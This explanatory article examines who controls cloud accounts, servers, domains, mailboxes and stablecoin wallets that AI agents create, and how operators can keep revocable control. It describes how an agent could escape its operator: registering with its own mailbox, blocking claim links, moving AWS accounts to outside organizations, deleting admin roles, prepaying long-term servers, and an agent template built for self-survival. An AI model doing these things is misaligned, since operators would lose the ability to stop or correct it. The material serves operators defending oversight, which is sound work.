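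An operator that discovers this can try to take over the agent's GitHub or Google login, but that may leave the agent another way to sign in. The sign-up also sets an AWS password, and AWS's redesigned sign-in page accepts an email address for accounts created this way. If the agent filled in the form, it has that password, so the operator has to change it too.

Control of an account opened with an agent's mailbox also depends on whose identity was used to open the mailbox. AgentMail, a company that gives agents their own inboxes, is in Stripe's catalog, so an agent working under its operator's Stripe login can get an inbox there and use it to open accounts elsewhere. The inbox belongs to an AgentMail account under the operator's email address, so the operator should be able to get into it and request password resets for those other accounts.

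### When the login belongs to an employee

For a company, an employee's personal login is probably a more common problem than an agent's own mailbox, and it can arise without any mistake by the agent. According to AWS's instructions, if the user is already signed in to a Google account in the browser, the sign-up uses that account. Many people are signed in to a personal Google account on a work computer, so an employee who asks a coding agent to put a company project online could easily end up with an AWS account tied to a personal Gmail address.

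That account is outside the employer's AWS organization, so the employer's security rules and spending controls don't apply to it. The new project belongs to the employee's own organization, whose policies AWS manages. The sign-up also creates an AWS Builder ID, a personal profile. When AWS (2025) added Google sign-in for these profiles, it explained that a Builder ID represents the individual and stays with them as their career changes. That suits someone learning to program, but an employer might want to keep the login when the employee leaves.

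The employer may not find out for months. Ganglani reports that customers can earn up to $100 of free credit on top of the first $100. While the credit lasts, there is usually no card, so no charge appears in the company's books. He also warns that the setup obscures whether a human or an agent took a given action. If the company later disputes a purchase, it may struggle to show who made it. In his view, AWS tools address much of this, but someone has to switch them on.

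The employee could add a colleague to the project as a collaborator. The colleague could then use the project's resources and perhaps shut down its servers, but the employee could remove the colleague at any time. A company added as a collaborator would likewise have access only as long as the employee allowed it.

If the employee signs in with a company Google account instead, the AWS account is still outside the employer's organization. But the employer controls the mailbox and can take over the login after the employee leaves, which is often enough to recover the account.

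Stripe Projects can split ownership in a similar way. When several people work on one project, each connects their own provider accounts, and the shared project files record whose "personal provider accounts" hold which resources. A team's website may therefore have its database in one colleague's account and its hosting in another's. A company that wants to own everything needs to decide in advance which Stripe login its agents will use, and that login should have a shared company email address.

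### When a platform vouches for its own users

Stripe is the first company to vouch for its signed-in users so that other providers can open accounts for them. Cloudflare calls a platform that does this an orchestrator, and any platform with signed-in users can apply to become one. The maker of a coding tool, for example, could create a Cloudflare account for a customer with one request and receive a token to act on the customer's behalf.

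The provider therefore depends on how carefully the platform checks its users. A platform that accepts any working email address could end up vouching for agents or fraudsters. InfoQ quotes a commenter who joked that automating domain registration would make it easier to commit fraud.

In April, Cloudflare promised that a more official specification of the protocol would follow soon. One of Stripe's partners already called it the "Agentic Provisioning Protocol" (Yip, *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects*). By late November, the nearest thing to a public specification was Stripe's guide for platforms. It covers an invitation-only preview, and Stripe warns that the details can change. For now, the rules about who owns what come from one company's documentation.

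Each customer of a platform gets its own Stripe account, which owns the customer's projects, provider connections, resources and credentials. Entering someone's email address as the contact does not establish who owns the account. Stripe may also require the owner's legal name, date of birth and a code sent by email. An agent with a mailbox could supply the code, so the protection depends on how well Stripe checks the name and date of birth.

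In the version Stripe recommends, some customers never log in to Stripe. The platform checks who they are and sends requests to Stripe with its own secret key. These customers own the resources but normally manage them through the platform. If the platform shuts down or suspends them, they would need to log in to each provider directly. An operator that uses such a platform should therefore test its login at every provider while the platform is still working.

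If Stripe has enabled the option, the platform can also charge a card it already has on file, so the customer might have to cancel the card in one place and manage the resources in another. The provider remains the seller either way, so a complaint about an unwanted server would still go to the provider.

### How much a spending limit helps

Stripe and AWS both offer spending limits. Stripe's limit caps what a provider may charge, but the provider decides what happens to a running service when it reaches the limit, and Stripe warns platforms not to assume that the service will either stop or continue. AWS pauses a project that reaches its limit, which stops the project's resources. According to AWS, the owner can restart the project by raising the limit.

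Stripe's limit also applies to each provider separately. Under the default, an agent can spend $300 a month across three providers, or $6,000 across 60. An operator that wants an overall budget has to split it into a limit for each provider.

Cheap prepaid purchases fit easily under such limits. If a domain name costs $12 a year, an agent could buy eight from one seller in a month for $96. Stripe's catalog lists at least four providers that sell domains, so the agent could buy 32 names for $384 without exceeding any limit, and another 32 the next month. Each name would keep working for the year already paid for, even if the operator cancelled the card. The operator can find and redirect the names if it owns the Stripe login. If the agent owns the login, the operator has no control over the names, although the limit has kept the bill down.

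AWS's limit is optional and available only on the paid plan. Ganglani points out that customers cannot reverse the upgrade to that plan and that it covers all their projects at once. Each limit, however, covers only one project. An operator that upgrades for one agent therefore has to set a limit on every other project too, or the agents working in those projects can run up bills with no limit.

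## Accounts claimed later, or never

Stripe's and AWS's new sign-ups both start from someone's existing login, but many agents now run in the background with nobody available to log in. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque argue in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that a login page stops such an agent completely, and that the agent may take its work to another host. Several providers therefore let agents build first and leave ownership until later. They give the agent a claimable account or resource, which has no owner at first. A person can take it over through a link before it expires. Other sellers never ask who the owner is.

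### How an agent gets a resource before anyone owns it

In June, Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts. If an agent tries to publish a website without being logged in, Cloudflare's command-line tool prints a message explaining how to retry with a temporary account. When the agent retries, Cloudflare creates the account, puts the site online and returns a claim link. The agent can test and change the site for 60 minutes. A person who wants to keep it opens the link, signs in to Cloudflare or creates an account, and confirms. If nobody finishes these steps within the hour, Cloudflare deletes the temporary account and everything in it, according to its *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*.

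The programmer Simon Willison had a coding agent build a small web tool and publish it this way, and found that it worked as advertised.

Cloudflare asks for a proof of work, a calculation that takes a computer some effort, rather than asking who is behind the request. The example in its documentation requires 16 million steps, each depending on the one before. One computer can probably finish that in under a minute, but the computing time adds up for someone who wants a million accounts. The tool also prints a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms of service, but Cloudflare may not know which operator has accepted them.

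Netlify (2026), another website host, added a similar option in March. Neon and Prisma's *create-db* offer temporary databases. Stripe offers sandboxes, which are practice environments for building a payment system. It gives users of app-building platforms much longer to claim a sandbox than it gives an agent working from the command line.

| Provider | What an agent can create without logging in | Time to claim it |
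|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A small website or application, with a database of up to 100 MB | 60 minutes |
| Netlify | A website | 1 hour |
| Prisma | A database | 24 hours, or less if the agent asks for less |
| Neon | A database of up to 100 MB | 72 hours |
| Stripe, from the command line | A payment sandbox | 7 days |
| Stripe, through an app-building platform | A payment sandbox | 60 days |

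Useful work can be lost when the deadline for claiming a database is short. If an agent finishes a database on Friday evening and its operator doesn't look until Monday, Prisma will have deleted it. In February 2025, Prisma (2025) kept unclaimed databases for up to a year, which gave forgetful users more time to claim them but left data stored with no owner.

Vercel's *Claim Deployments* describes two arrangements for websites hosted on Vercel. An agent can publish a temporary site that expires if nobody claims it. An app-building platform can also publish a site in its own Vercel account and send the user a transfer link that lasts 24 hours. If the user ignores the link, the site presumably stays in the platform's account.

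### Who can use the claim link

Whoever has a claim link can usually take the resource. Vercel warns users not to share the link, because "anyone with it can claim the project". Cloudflare gives the same warning and tells platforms to keep the link out of their logs. If an agent pastes its claim link into a public bug report, a stranger could claim the site first. At Vercel, attached databases from certain suppliers move with the project, so the stranger could also get the customer data. The operator would then have to convince the provider that an account with no name on it was meant for them.

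When a sandbox is created through a platform, Stripe emails the claim link to the address the platform entered for the operator and sends a reminder a week before deletion, according to Stripe's *Create claimable sandboxes for your app-building platform's users*. The operator therefore hears about the sandbox even if the agent crashes, provided that the address is correct.

An agent might also be able to claim the resource on its own. Prisma tells agents to show the link to a human, because claiming requires a Prisma account, "so a person has to do it". But the claim page requires a GitHub or Google login, and an agent controlling a browser already logged in to either could perhaps complete the claim. Vercel and Cloudflare let the visitor create an account on the spot, and their instructions don't mention any check that the visitor is the operator.

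WorkOS, which sells login software, publishes a protocol called auth.md for this kind of sign-up, and Neon uses it. WorkOS's *User claimed* points out that the claim goes through the provider's ordinary login page, so any bot detection or second login step there also applies to the claim. An agent that could get through a provider's normal sign-up could therefore probably claim its own resource.

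The protocol also has a stricter version, in which the agent must give a user's email address when it registers and gets no access until that user has logged in and entered a six-digit code. This would work well for an operator if the agent gave the operator's address, but an agent that gave the address of its own mailbox might be able to complete the claim alone.

### What changes when someone claims it

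None of the providers in the table takes money for a resource before someone claims it, so an agent cannot leave prepaid server time in an unclaimed account. Neon asks for no payment details, and it withholds file storage, AI models and its service for running programs until a person claims the project. Prisma asks for no credit card. Cloudflare's temporary accounts cover a short list of products that doesn't include domain names. Stripe's sandboxes come with test keys, which cannot move real money.

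An agent could try to keep a website online by republishing it every hour, since Cloudflare will create a new temporary account when the old one expires. But Cloudflare limits how quickly anyone can create these accounts, and another computer would have to keep sending the requests. If an operator switched off that computer, the website would go offline within the hour.

Claiming a resource makes it part of an ordinary account, where the owner can add a payment card. If the agent claimed it with its own mailbox, the agent can start buying things there, and no deadline will remove what it buys.

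A person who claims a resource also needs to know whether the agent still has working keys to it. Neon has the strictest policy. It cancels the agent's project key, access tokens and database password as soon as the person continues from the claim page to Neon, and they stay cancelled even if the person never completes the transfer. The agent keeps a credential that only lets it check on the claim and request a new code, and Neon cancels that too when the transfer is complete.

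Other services let the agent's key keep working after someone claims the account. The key that Stripe issues for an AI agent works for seven days after a platform's user claims the sandbox. At AgentMail, the agent's key still works after a human claims the inbox. Zinc's *Claim a Sandbox* describes a claim that moves the agent's order history and key into a real account "without breaking the agent that created it".

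Keeping the same keys after a claim is convenient for an operator who trusts the agent. But WorkOS warns that unless the provider replaces them, anyone who copied a key before the claim keeps access afterwards and gains the claimed account's wider permissions. An operator can cut off that access by replacing every key immediately after claiming the account.

### Mailboxes that belong to agents

An agent with its own mailbox may not need a claim link, because it can complete an ordinary sign-up by itself. WorkOS gives the example of telling an agent to join Substack, a newsletter service, with its AgentMail address. AgentMail suggests that agents use their inboxes to sign up for services and receive two-factor login codes.

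The operator may be able to read the agent's mailbox too. Nylas creates each agent's mailbox under a developer's Nylas key, and anyone with that key can read the mail and delete the mailbox. An operator that keeps the key can therefore request a password reset from a hosting company and read the reset email.

At AgentMail, an operator's control depends on what the agent entered. If the agent gave a person's email address when it signed up, repeating the sign-up with that address replaces a lost key. If it gave none, it can attach a person's address later, and AgentMail sends a code to that address. Once an address is attached, only someone whose AgentMail account uses it can claim the inbox, and after the agent enters the code, nobody can. An agent that attached the wrong person's address, by mistake or deliberately, could therefore keep its operator from using the claim page.

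Closing a mailbox doesn't close the accounts registered to it. Nylas advises developers who create a new mailbox for each sign-up to delete it afterwards, so that inactive ones don't accumulate. This is sensible for test accounts, but if the agent used the mailbox to rent a server for a year, deleting the mailbox leaves the server running and removes the means of recovering the account, and the agent may still know the password.

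The operator then has to persuade the hosting company's support staff. Vultr calls access to the registered email address "critical for account recovery". According to its *How Can I Get Support*, locked-out customers can either write from that address or fill in a form that includes it so that staff can verify who they are. An operator that has deleted the mailbox can use only the form. Operators can avoid this by logging in to the hosting account and replacing the agent's address with their own before they delete the mailbox.

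Recreating a deleted address may also work if the operator owns its domain. Cloudflare's email service, for example, can send mail for different addresses at a company's own domain to different agents. AgentMail doesn't release a lost inbox's username for a new sign-up, which prevents both the operator and strangers from claiming the address again and using it to reset passwords on linked accounts.

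Nylas also lets developers accept mail only from the domains they expect. Nylas suggests this to keep the inbox clean, but the rule could also stop an agent from confirming accounts at companies the operator hasn't approved. The operator would have to keep the Nylas key from the agent, which could presumably use it to change the rule.

### Paying without an account

Some sellers have removed the need for an account by using a payment standard called x402. The name comes from 402, a little-used web response code that means "Payment Required", as 404 means "Not Found". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created the standard, and in September 2025 Cloudflare and Coinbase announced a foundation to promote it, according to *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues.

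Cloudflare describes a purchase in four steps:

1. The agent's program requests something, such as a page or a calculation.
2. The seller's server replies with a price and says where to pay.
3. The program sends the request again with proof of payment.
4. The server checks the payment and returns what the agent asked for, with a receipt.

The agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency. It usually pays in USDC, which is worth about a dollar. The buyer doesn't need to register or get an API key first.

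Sellers have good reasons to like this. x402 contrasts it with the usual process, in which a customer creates an account, passes an identity check, buys credits in advance and manages an API key. It also lists chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed card payment back from the seller, as a drawback of existing payments. Papper emphasizes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an agent can compare dozens of services for $10 if each costs a few cents to try. Card fees would make payments that small pointless.

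Buyers also gain privacy. Someone who wants one answer from a medical database has little reason to give its operator a name and address, and the operator cannot leak details it never collected.

For purchases like these, the lack of an account hardly matters to the operator, because nothing keeps running after the agent has its answer. But agents can also buy server time without an account. x402station's *vpsagent.fly.dev* lists a seller, VpsAgent, that rents servers for 30 or 365 days, at $9.99 to $359.99, with "no API keys, no accounts". VpsAgent takes payment only once the server is reachable. prim.sh offers a server for a single paid request. Bankless describes a third seller, Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and the use of language models for stablecoins, without registration or an identity check.

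These sellers are obscure, and it isn't clear how many servers they rent out. x402station had discovered VpsAgent only three hours before the listing, and its automatic checks tested the price list rather than a rental.

### When a key takes the place of an owner

Someone still controls a server bought this way. Administrators typically log in to a rented server with a secret key, a long code stored in a file, and the server accepts anyone who has it. A second key controls the crypto wallet used to pay for the server. With no name, password or recovery address on file, whoever holds these keys is the owner in practice.

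If the agent holds both keys, the operator has no way to take over the account. Suppose the agent has rented a server for 365 days at $359.99. The operator can stop sending money to the wallet, which may prevent a renewal, but the server will run until the year ends. The operator cannot request a password reset, because there is no password. It can show that it funded the wallet, since transfers of these tokens appear on a public ledger, but the seller never promised anything to whoever funded the wallet.

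An operator that keeps a copy of the server's key can still be locked out, because an agent that administers a server can change which keys it accepts. At an ordinary hosting company, the account owner could still shut the server down from the control panel, whatever the agent had changed. A seller without accounts could offer something similar by accepting shutdown orders from whoever controls the wallet that paid. An operator that kept the wallet key to itself, and had its own software approve the agent's payments, would then have revocable control. Before allowing such a purchase, an operator should find out whether the seller accepts these orders.

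### Cloudflare's wallets

Cloudflare's planned wallets give the operator control of the money. The company announced them on August 4, 2026, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026). A person holds the main wallet, called an Account Wallet, and can set an allowance, a maximum size for each payment and a list of approved sellers. Agents spend from Virtual Wallets through API keys. On August 19, customers could only reserve a name, which Cloudflare said could not yet send, receive or hold funds.

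The name is meant to give sellers a stable identity to recognize. An agent that does research for a company called Example might appear as research.example.cloudflare.pay. But Papper says it will be "completely optional" for agents to declare who they are, and Fortune (2026) also reports an option to remain pseudonymous. Papper says an unidentified agent, like a person using a VPN to hide their internet address, isn't necessarily untrustworthy but has more to prove.

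If the agent gives the name, a seller would at least have a record connecting the server to the operator. Otherwise, the operator would again have to argue from payment records. Operators that let agents buy anything lasting should therefore require those agents to identify themselves.

Like Stripe's spending limit, a small allowance still leaves room for prepaid purchases. Papper suggests that people need to worry less about an agent responsible for $10 than about one responsible for $1,000, but $10 is enough to look at x402station's catalog, for which it lists a price of one cent, and to pay for VpsAgent's cheapest long-term server, which costs $9.99. An operator could prevent the purchase by leaving server sellers off the approved list, which would do more than lowering the allowance.

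### The objection to agents that pay their own way

Even a careful budget can fail to limit an agent that earns money. Bankless describes Automaton, a free template for agents from the makers of Conway. An agent built from it monitors its wallet balance, economizes when the balance runs low, and stops if it reaches zero, so it has to earn enough to pay for its own computing. Bankless calls survival "the design goal, not task completion", and finds this somewhat concerning given how far language models have gone to avoid being turned off.

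Defenders could argue that customers discipline such an agent, since it stops when nobody will pay for its work. But an agent that sells something harmful might still earn plenty, and its operator couldn't stop it by withholding funds. If the agent also holds the keys to its server, the operator would have to ask the server's seller to intervene.

### What happens if nobody acts

An operator may not notice for weeks that an agent has created something. If the resource is claimable, the operator loses some work in that time, but nothing is left running. Neon, for instance, deletes an unclaimed database after three days, whether or not the agent cooperates. But a prepaid server that depends on the agent's mailbox or key keeps running until the end of its term, which could be most of a year away.

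Sellers that don't use accounts could get closer to the safer outcome by renting for short periods. VpsAgent already rents small servers for 1, 6 or 24 hours, at $0.50 to $5. An agent that had to pay again every day would lose its server within a day of losing its money.

At these prices, however, few agents would choose to rent by the day for a month. If the $5 buys 24 hours, 30 daily rentals cost $150, while a more powerful server starts at $9.99 for 30 days. An agent told to keep costs down would pay for the month in advance.

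## Root users, organizations and tenants

A company with many cloud accounts usually groups them under one administrator, who can restrict, enter or close any account in the group. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure all offer a version of this grouping. If an agent's account is in such a group, the agent's mailbox may still be the address on file, but access to that mailbox no longer determines who controls the account.

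### Management accounts and member accounts

At AWS, the account that sets up an organization becomes its management account, and all other accounts in the organization are member accounts. The management account pays for everything the member accounts use.

The management account's other powers depend on which features the organization has enabled. With "all features" on, it can close member accounts and set rules for them. With only consolidated billing, it pays the members' bills but has little authority over them. It cannot close a member account, so someone has to sign in to that account as its root user to do so. A company that grouped its accounts only to get a single invoice could therefore be paying for an agent's account that it cannot close.

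A single command creates a member account. In a demonstration by AWS, the command contains only an email address and an account name. AWS bills the management account, so it doesn't ask for a card. It also doesn't ask for the phone code that its ordinary sign-up requires.

AWS also gives each account created this way a role, which is a set of permissions that a user can take on temporarily. The role, named OrganizationAccountAccessRole, has full administrative rights, and administrators in the management account can use it to enter the member account. An operator can therefore inspect and delete what an agent has built without knowing any of the account's passwords.

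An agent with full administrative rights in its own member account could delete that role. To prevent this, AWS advises companies to restrict who can change powerful roles, which they can do with the policies described below.

### Removing the root login

Every AWS account used to come with a root password, and companies with hundreds or thousands of accounts had to protect each one. AWS now lets them manage root logins centrally. New accounts created inside an organization have no root password by default. For older member accounts, an administrator can delete the root user's password, access keys and signing certificates and turn off its multi-factor authentication. AWS has published a script that deletes root passwords across an organization, except for any accounts the company excludes.

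Central management also blocks password recovery for member accounts without root credentials, because otherwise anyone with access to the root mailbox could replace a deleted password. If an agent creates a member account with its own mailbox as the root email address, AWS will send notices about the account to that mailbox, but the agent cannot use it to become the root user.

This protection depends on the company turning on central management. AWS still says in its instructions for leaving an organization that someone in a member account can recover its root password. If central management is off, an agent with access to the root user's mailbox might be able to do the same.

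An administrator can also allow root password recovery for a single account. AWS warns that anyone with access to the root mailbox can then reset the password and sign in. If that mailbox belongs to the agent, the operator should first use the management account to change the root email address.

Deleting root credentials doesn't affect any other users the agent has created, so the operator still has to check for them.

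### Fifteen-minute root sessions

A few tasks used to require the root user, so AWS needed a substitute for companies that had deleted it. An administrator can now open a root session in a member account, which lasts at most 15 minutes and allows one of five tasks:

- checking which root credentials the account has;
- deleting them;
- allowing password recovery;
- removing a policy that locks everyone out of a storage bucket, which is AWS's name for a container of files;
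- removing a similar policy from a message queue, which programs use to pass each other work.

The last two deal with a mistake an agent could easily make. An agent told to tighten security might write a rule that denies everyone access to a bucket, including the agent and the company's administrators. Previously, only the root user could undo this. Now an administrator can open a session for that one task, delete the rule and write a better one. AWS records these sessions in its activity log, so a company can check who opened them.

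A root session can't be used to stop a server, cancel a purchase or close an account. An operator would use the administrative role to stop a server, and can close the account from the management account.

### What a service control policy can forbid

Service control policies limit what anyone in a member account can do, including its root user, but grant no permissions themselves. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an action succeeds only if both the policies above the account and the permissions inside it allow it. An agent with every permission in its own account still can't buy a domain name if a policy above the account forbids it.

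An operator could use them to prevent an agent's account from making long-term commitments, registering domains, subscribing to Marketplace software, or starting servers in countries where the company does no business.

AWS manages the organizations of customers who use its new sign-up, and it publishes the policies it applies to them. One statement, "BlockOrgEscape", forbids closing the account, leaving the organization, accepting an invitation to another one and setting up a separate login system. According to AWS's *Managed policies for your organization*, this policy stays in place even after the customer switches on advanced features. Another set of policies applies as a project approaches its spending limit and forbids creating servers, databases and storage. A company that runs its own organization could copy either.

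Policies are less useful for stopping an agent from creating more member accounts. Administrators normally create member accounts from the management account, where the policies don't apply, so an operator has to withhold that permission from the agent there.

A policy also doesn't stop what is already running. If an operator forbids new servers at noon, a server that the agent started at eleven will keep working, and any program on it can still use the internet. The operator has to enter the account and shut the server down, and the policy can then keep the agent from restarting it. The order matters because the policy also applies to the role the operator uses to enter the account, so an operator that first forbids every action there could lock itself out until it loosens the policy.

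AWS lists a few actions that these policies cannot restrict. One is signing up for its Enterprise support plan as the root user, which is another reason to delete root credentials. The policies also cannot restrict tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers pay people to do small online jobs, so an operator that wants to prevent an agent from hiring people there needs another safeguard.

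If an administrator turns off this type of policy for the organization, AWS detaches every policy of that type. Turning it back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, so someone has to reattach the others by hand.

### How a member account can leave

A user with the right permission inside a member account can remove that account from the organization unless a policy forbids it. The management account then stops paying for the account's new charges, and the organization's policies no longer apply to it. AWS notes that users in the account may then have more permissions than before.

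An account leaving its organization previously had to become a standalone account first, so someone had to supply contact details, a working payment method and a verified phone number. An agent without a card or phone would probably have failed at this step. An account created inside the organization also has to be at least four days old before it can leave.

Since November 2025, an AWS account has been able to move directly to another organization without first becoming a standalone account (AWS, 2025). The new organization sends an invitation, the account accepts it, and nobody has to enter a payment method by hand. This helps when one company buys another. It also means that an agent with permission to leave its current organization, and an invitation from one its operator doesn't control, can move the account without a card or phone of its own. The operator of the new organization would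 then pay the bills and set the rules.

The operator might not notice the move immediately. When a member account accepts an invitation, AWS records this in that account's activity log, not the management account's. AWS emails the owner of the inviting organization and the owner of the member account about the move, but the member account owner's address may be the agent's mailbox.

The operator may still have a way back in, because AWS doesn't delete the administrative role when an account leaves an organization. To shut its operator out, an agent would also have to remove that role. But forbidding the account to leave or accept invitations is safer for the operator than relying on a leftover role.

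### Bringing in an account from outside

An account opened through the ordinary sign-up can join an organization later if the operator sends an invitation and someone in the account accepts it within 15 days. If an agent opened the account, accepting the invitation requires either the agent's cooperation or a working login with enough permissions.

An account that joins this way differs from one created inside the organization. It still has its root user, with whatever password the agent chose. AWS's *Managing account invitations with Amazon Organizations* also says that AWS doesn't add the administrative role to invited accounts, so someone has to create it. As soon as the account joins, the operator's policies apply to it, and AWS stops using the account's own payment method and charges the management account for everything the new member uses.

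An operator should have its policies ready before it sends the invitation. Once the account has joined, the operator can delete the root credentials through central management, put its own address on the account and create the administrative role. Until then, it could be paying for an account whose root login still belongs to the agent, although its policies already limit what that login can do. An organization that has only consolidated billing doesn't have those policies.

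### The $1,200 server in a member account

In the invented example, the agent spent $1,200 on a year of server time. At an ordinary host, that buys a particular server for 12 months. AWS instead meters its servers, and a customer who wants a lower price commits to paying for one or three years of use.

One such commitment is a reserved instance. AWS's *How Reserved Instance discounts are applied* describes it as a billing discount that AWS applies to any running server matching the specification. Some reserved instances also guarantee capacity for that server in a particular data center zone. The customer can pay in full upfront, partly upfront or in monthly installments, but owes the full price even if no server ever runs.

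Suppose the agent works in a member account. It buys a one-year reserved instance for $1,200 upfront and starts a matching server. The commitment belongs to the member account, and AWS charges the management account for it.

Three hours later, the operator wants to stop the agent, so they use the administrative role to enter the account, shut down the server and remove the agent's access. Cancelling the card on the management account makes little sense now, because that card pays for the whole company's use of AWS.

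By default, AWS shares the discount across the organization, applying it first to matching servers in the account that bought the commitment and then to matching servers in other accounts. If another team runs a matching server around the clock, its bill falls, and the company recovers most of the value of the $1,200. A Linux reserved instance that covers a whole region can usually apply to other sizes in the same family, so one bought for a medium server can cover two small ones. But any guarantee of capacity stays with the account that bought it.

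If nobody in the company runs a suitable server, the discount goes unused. The management account can also limit which accounts receive it, according to AWS's *Reserved Instances and Savings Plans discount sharing*. A company that normally keeps each team's discounts separate might want to loosen that limit after stopping an agent.

### Returning or reselling the commitment

Instead, the agent could have bought a Savings Plan, which commits the customer to spending a fixed amount per hour on AWS computing for one or three years. A one-year plan totaling $1,200 commits the customer to about 14 cents an hour.

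According to AWS's *Returning a purchased Savings Plan*, a customer can return a Savings Plan of up to $100 an hour within seven days of buying it and get back everything paid upfront. But the customer must return it in the same calendar month, measured in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If an agent bought a plan at noon UTC on November 30, the operator would have only 12 hours to return it.

Someone with the right permission has to make the return from the account that bought the plan. The administrative role should be enough, unless the operator has responded to the purchase by forbidding all Savings Plans actions, which would also block the return. It would be better to forbid only new purchases. AWS also allows only 10 returns per management account in a calendar year, according to its *Quotas and restrictions*, so if an agent bought 11 small plans, the operator would have to keep at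 least one.

Reserved instances have no comparable return period, but customers can offer them for sale on a marketplace that AWS runs. AWS says a customer has to sign in as the root user to register as a seller. An operator that sensibly deleted the member account's root credentials would have to allow password recovery again before it could register.

It is less clear whether AWS will move a commitment between accounts in an organization. A post by AWS describes software that detects closed accounts and automatically files requests for AWS support staff to move their unused commitments. On AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, one person wrote that support staff can transfer a Savings Plan within an organization, but a customer said an AWS account manager had told them the opposite. An operator can request a transfer but shouldn't count on getting one.

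Customers can also queue a reserved instance purchase up to three years in advance, according to AWS's *How billing works with Reserved Instances*, so that a new discount begins when the old one ends. A careful agent might queue next year's commitment when it sets up a server, so an operator that shuts the agent down should look for queued purchases as well as completed ones.

AWS advises companies to keep their commitments in a separate finance account. It gives this advice for company reorganizations, but the arrangement also avoids most of these problems. A person could buy commitments in the finance account, while a policy forbids the agent's account from buying any. The agent's server would still get the lower price through sharing, and the commitment would be unaffected if the operator later closed the agent's account.

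### What happens when the account moves, closes or is suspended

If the agent's account moves to another organization, its commitments move too, according to AWS (2025). The operator's other teams lose the discount, and the new organization can benefit from the $1,200 the operator already paid. The operator also can no longer return a Savings Plan, because AWS accepts returns only under the management account that was in charge when the customer bought it.

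In an AWS organization with all features enabled, the operator can close a member account from the management account, without the member account's root login. Closure may take several hours to reach every AWS service and region, so an operator that urgently wants a server off should shut it down first. AWS keeps the closed account's contents for 90 days, during which the operator can ask to reopen it, and then deletes nearly everything. If the operator reopens the account, charges for whatever remained there start again.

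After an account closes, the management account still has to pay the bills for its reserved instance. Other accounts in the organization can receive the discount for the first 90 days, until AWS permanently deletes the closed account. If the operator in the example had chosen monthly installments of $100 and closed the account after the first one, it would owe another $1,100 and get at most three months of discounts for it. An operator with other suitable servers would do better to remove the agent, keep the empty account open and use the discount for the full year.

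AWS also lets an organization close only 10% of its member accounts in any 30 days, with a minimum limit of 10 accounts and a maximum of 1,000. If an agent with rights in the management account created 50 accounts in a small organization, the operator could close 10 immediately but would need about four months to close the rest. In the meantime, the operator could shut down the servers in the remaining accounts and use a policy to keep those accounts empty.

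The operator has the fewest options when AWS suspends an account. It can't use the commitment in that account or move the account to another organization, but it may still have to pay. The operator could also cause a suspension by canceling the management account's card to stop one agent. If AWS then can't collect the bill, every account in the organization may be at risk of suspension.

### When one party pays and another is in charge

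When an outside account pays an AWS organization's bills, the original management account keeps complete control of the organization, according to AWS's *Transfer billing management to external accounts*. Resellers use this arrangement to buy AWS services for their customers. Either side can withdraw at any time, but the transfer then continues until the end of that month or the next. A payer that learns about an agent's purchases on the 2nd of the month could therefore still be responsible for new charges for several weeks. It also cannot return a Savings Plan it is paying for, because only the account that bought the plan can request a return.

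Google Cloud separates payment from control for every customer. A company's organization is linked to its Google Workspace or Cloud Identity domain. The organization contains folders, the folders contain projects, and the projects contain the servers and databases. Permissions pass downward, so an administrator of the whole organization can get into any of its projects, and a project's owner cannot remove rights granted higher up. A project that an employee creates inside the organization belongs to the company, which keeps it when the employee leaves. Projects have no root user. The most powerful logins belong to the super administrators of the company's Google domain.

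Google Cloud charges each project to a billing account, which has its own administrators. They can unlink the project, which stops its paid services. A payer can therefore switch off a server without having any rights in the project, which a payer under AWS's billing transfer cannot do. But someone who controls the project and has access to another billing account can link the project to that one and continue. Google also offers discounts to customers who commit to one or three years, and customers cannot cancel these commitments.

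A person can move a project between organizations if they have the necessary permissions in both. Companies can restrict which organizations may receive their projects. The move doesn't change the billing link, so a company may keep paying for a project it no longer controls until someone removes the link.

In Azure, the tenant is a company's directory of users and their logins, and a subscription contains the servers. Each subscription accepts logins from one tenant. Companies can sort subscriptions into management groups and apply policies to a whole group. The tenant's most powerful users, called global administrators, don't automatically have access to every subscription, but they can grant it to themselves. If an agent creates a subscription in its operator's tenant and is the subscription's only owner, a global administrator can still take control.

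Azure customers can transfer the billing for a subscription to another party without changing its tenant, or move the subscription to another tenant while the same party keeps paying. Changing the tenant removes the permissions that users had under the old one, so the previous administrators lose access while their company may still receive the bill. An administrator can block subscriptions from leaving a tenant, and an operator whose agent owns a subscription should do this before giving the agent any work.

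| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's servers are | A member account | A project | A subscription |
| Who can take control from above | Administrators in the management account | Administrators of the organization | Global administrators of the tenant |
| Who pays | The management account, or an outside account that has taken over the bill | The billing account linked to the project | The billing account responsible for the subscription |
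| After a move to another organization or tenant | The new organization sets the rules and pays | The new organization sets the rules, but the old billing account pays until someone changes the link | The new tenant decides who can log in, but the old payer may stay |

### Where the operator's control ends

At AWS, the operator's control depends on keeping agents out of the management account. Service control policies don't apply there, so an agent with broad rights in it could detach the policies from every other account, create new accounts or allow password recovery where the operator had barred it. Someone might give an agent these rights just so it can find savings in the company's cloud bill, though permission to read the billing data would be enough for that.

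The management account also has to keep its own root login. AWS recommends that no single person have access to both the mailbox and the phone used to recover it. The same precaution applies to an agent that reads a shared company mailbox, because the agent already has access to one of them if that mailbox receives the root user's mail.

AWS advises companies to manage root logins from a separate security account, so that staff rarely need to enter the management account. Service control policies do apply to that security account. But anyone with the right permissions there can open root sessions across the organization, so an agent shouldn't have access to it either.

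Policies on member accounts also don't restrict users from outside the organization. AWS gives the example that if a storage bucket's own rules let in users from an outside account, a service control policy on the bucket's account doesn't apply to them. An agent could open a second AWS account outside the organization and use the bucket's rules to give it access to the company's files. If the operator then removed the agent from the member account, the second account could still read the files until the operator changed the bucket's rules or closed the member account.

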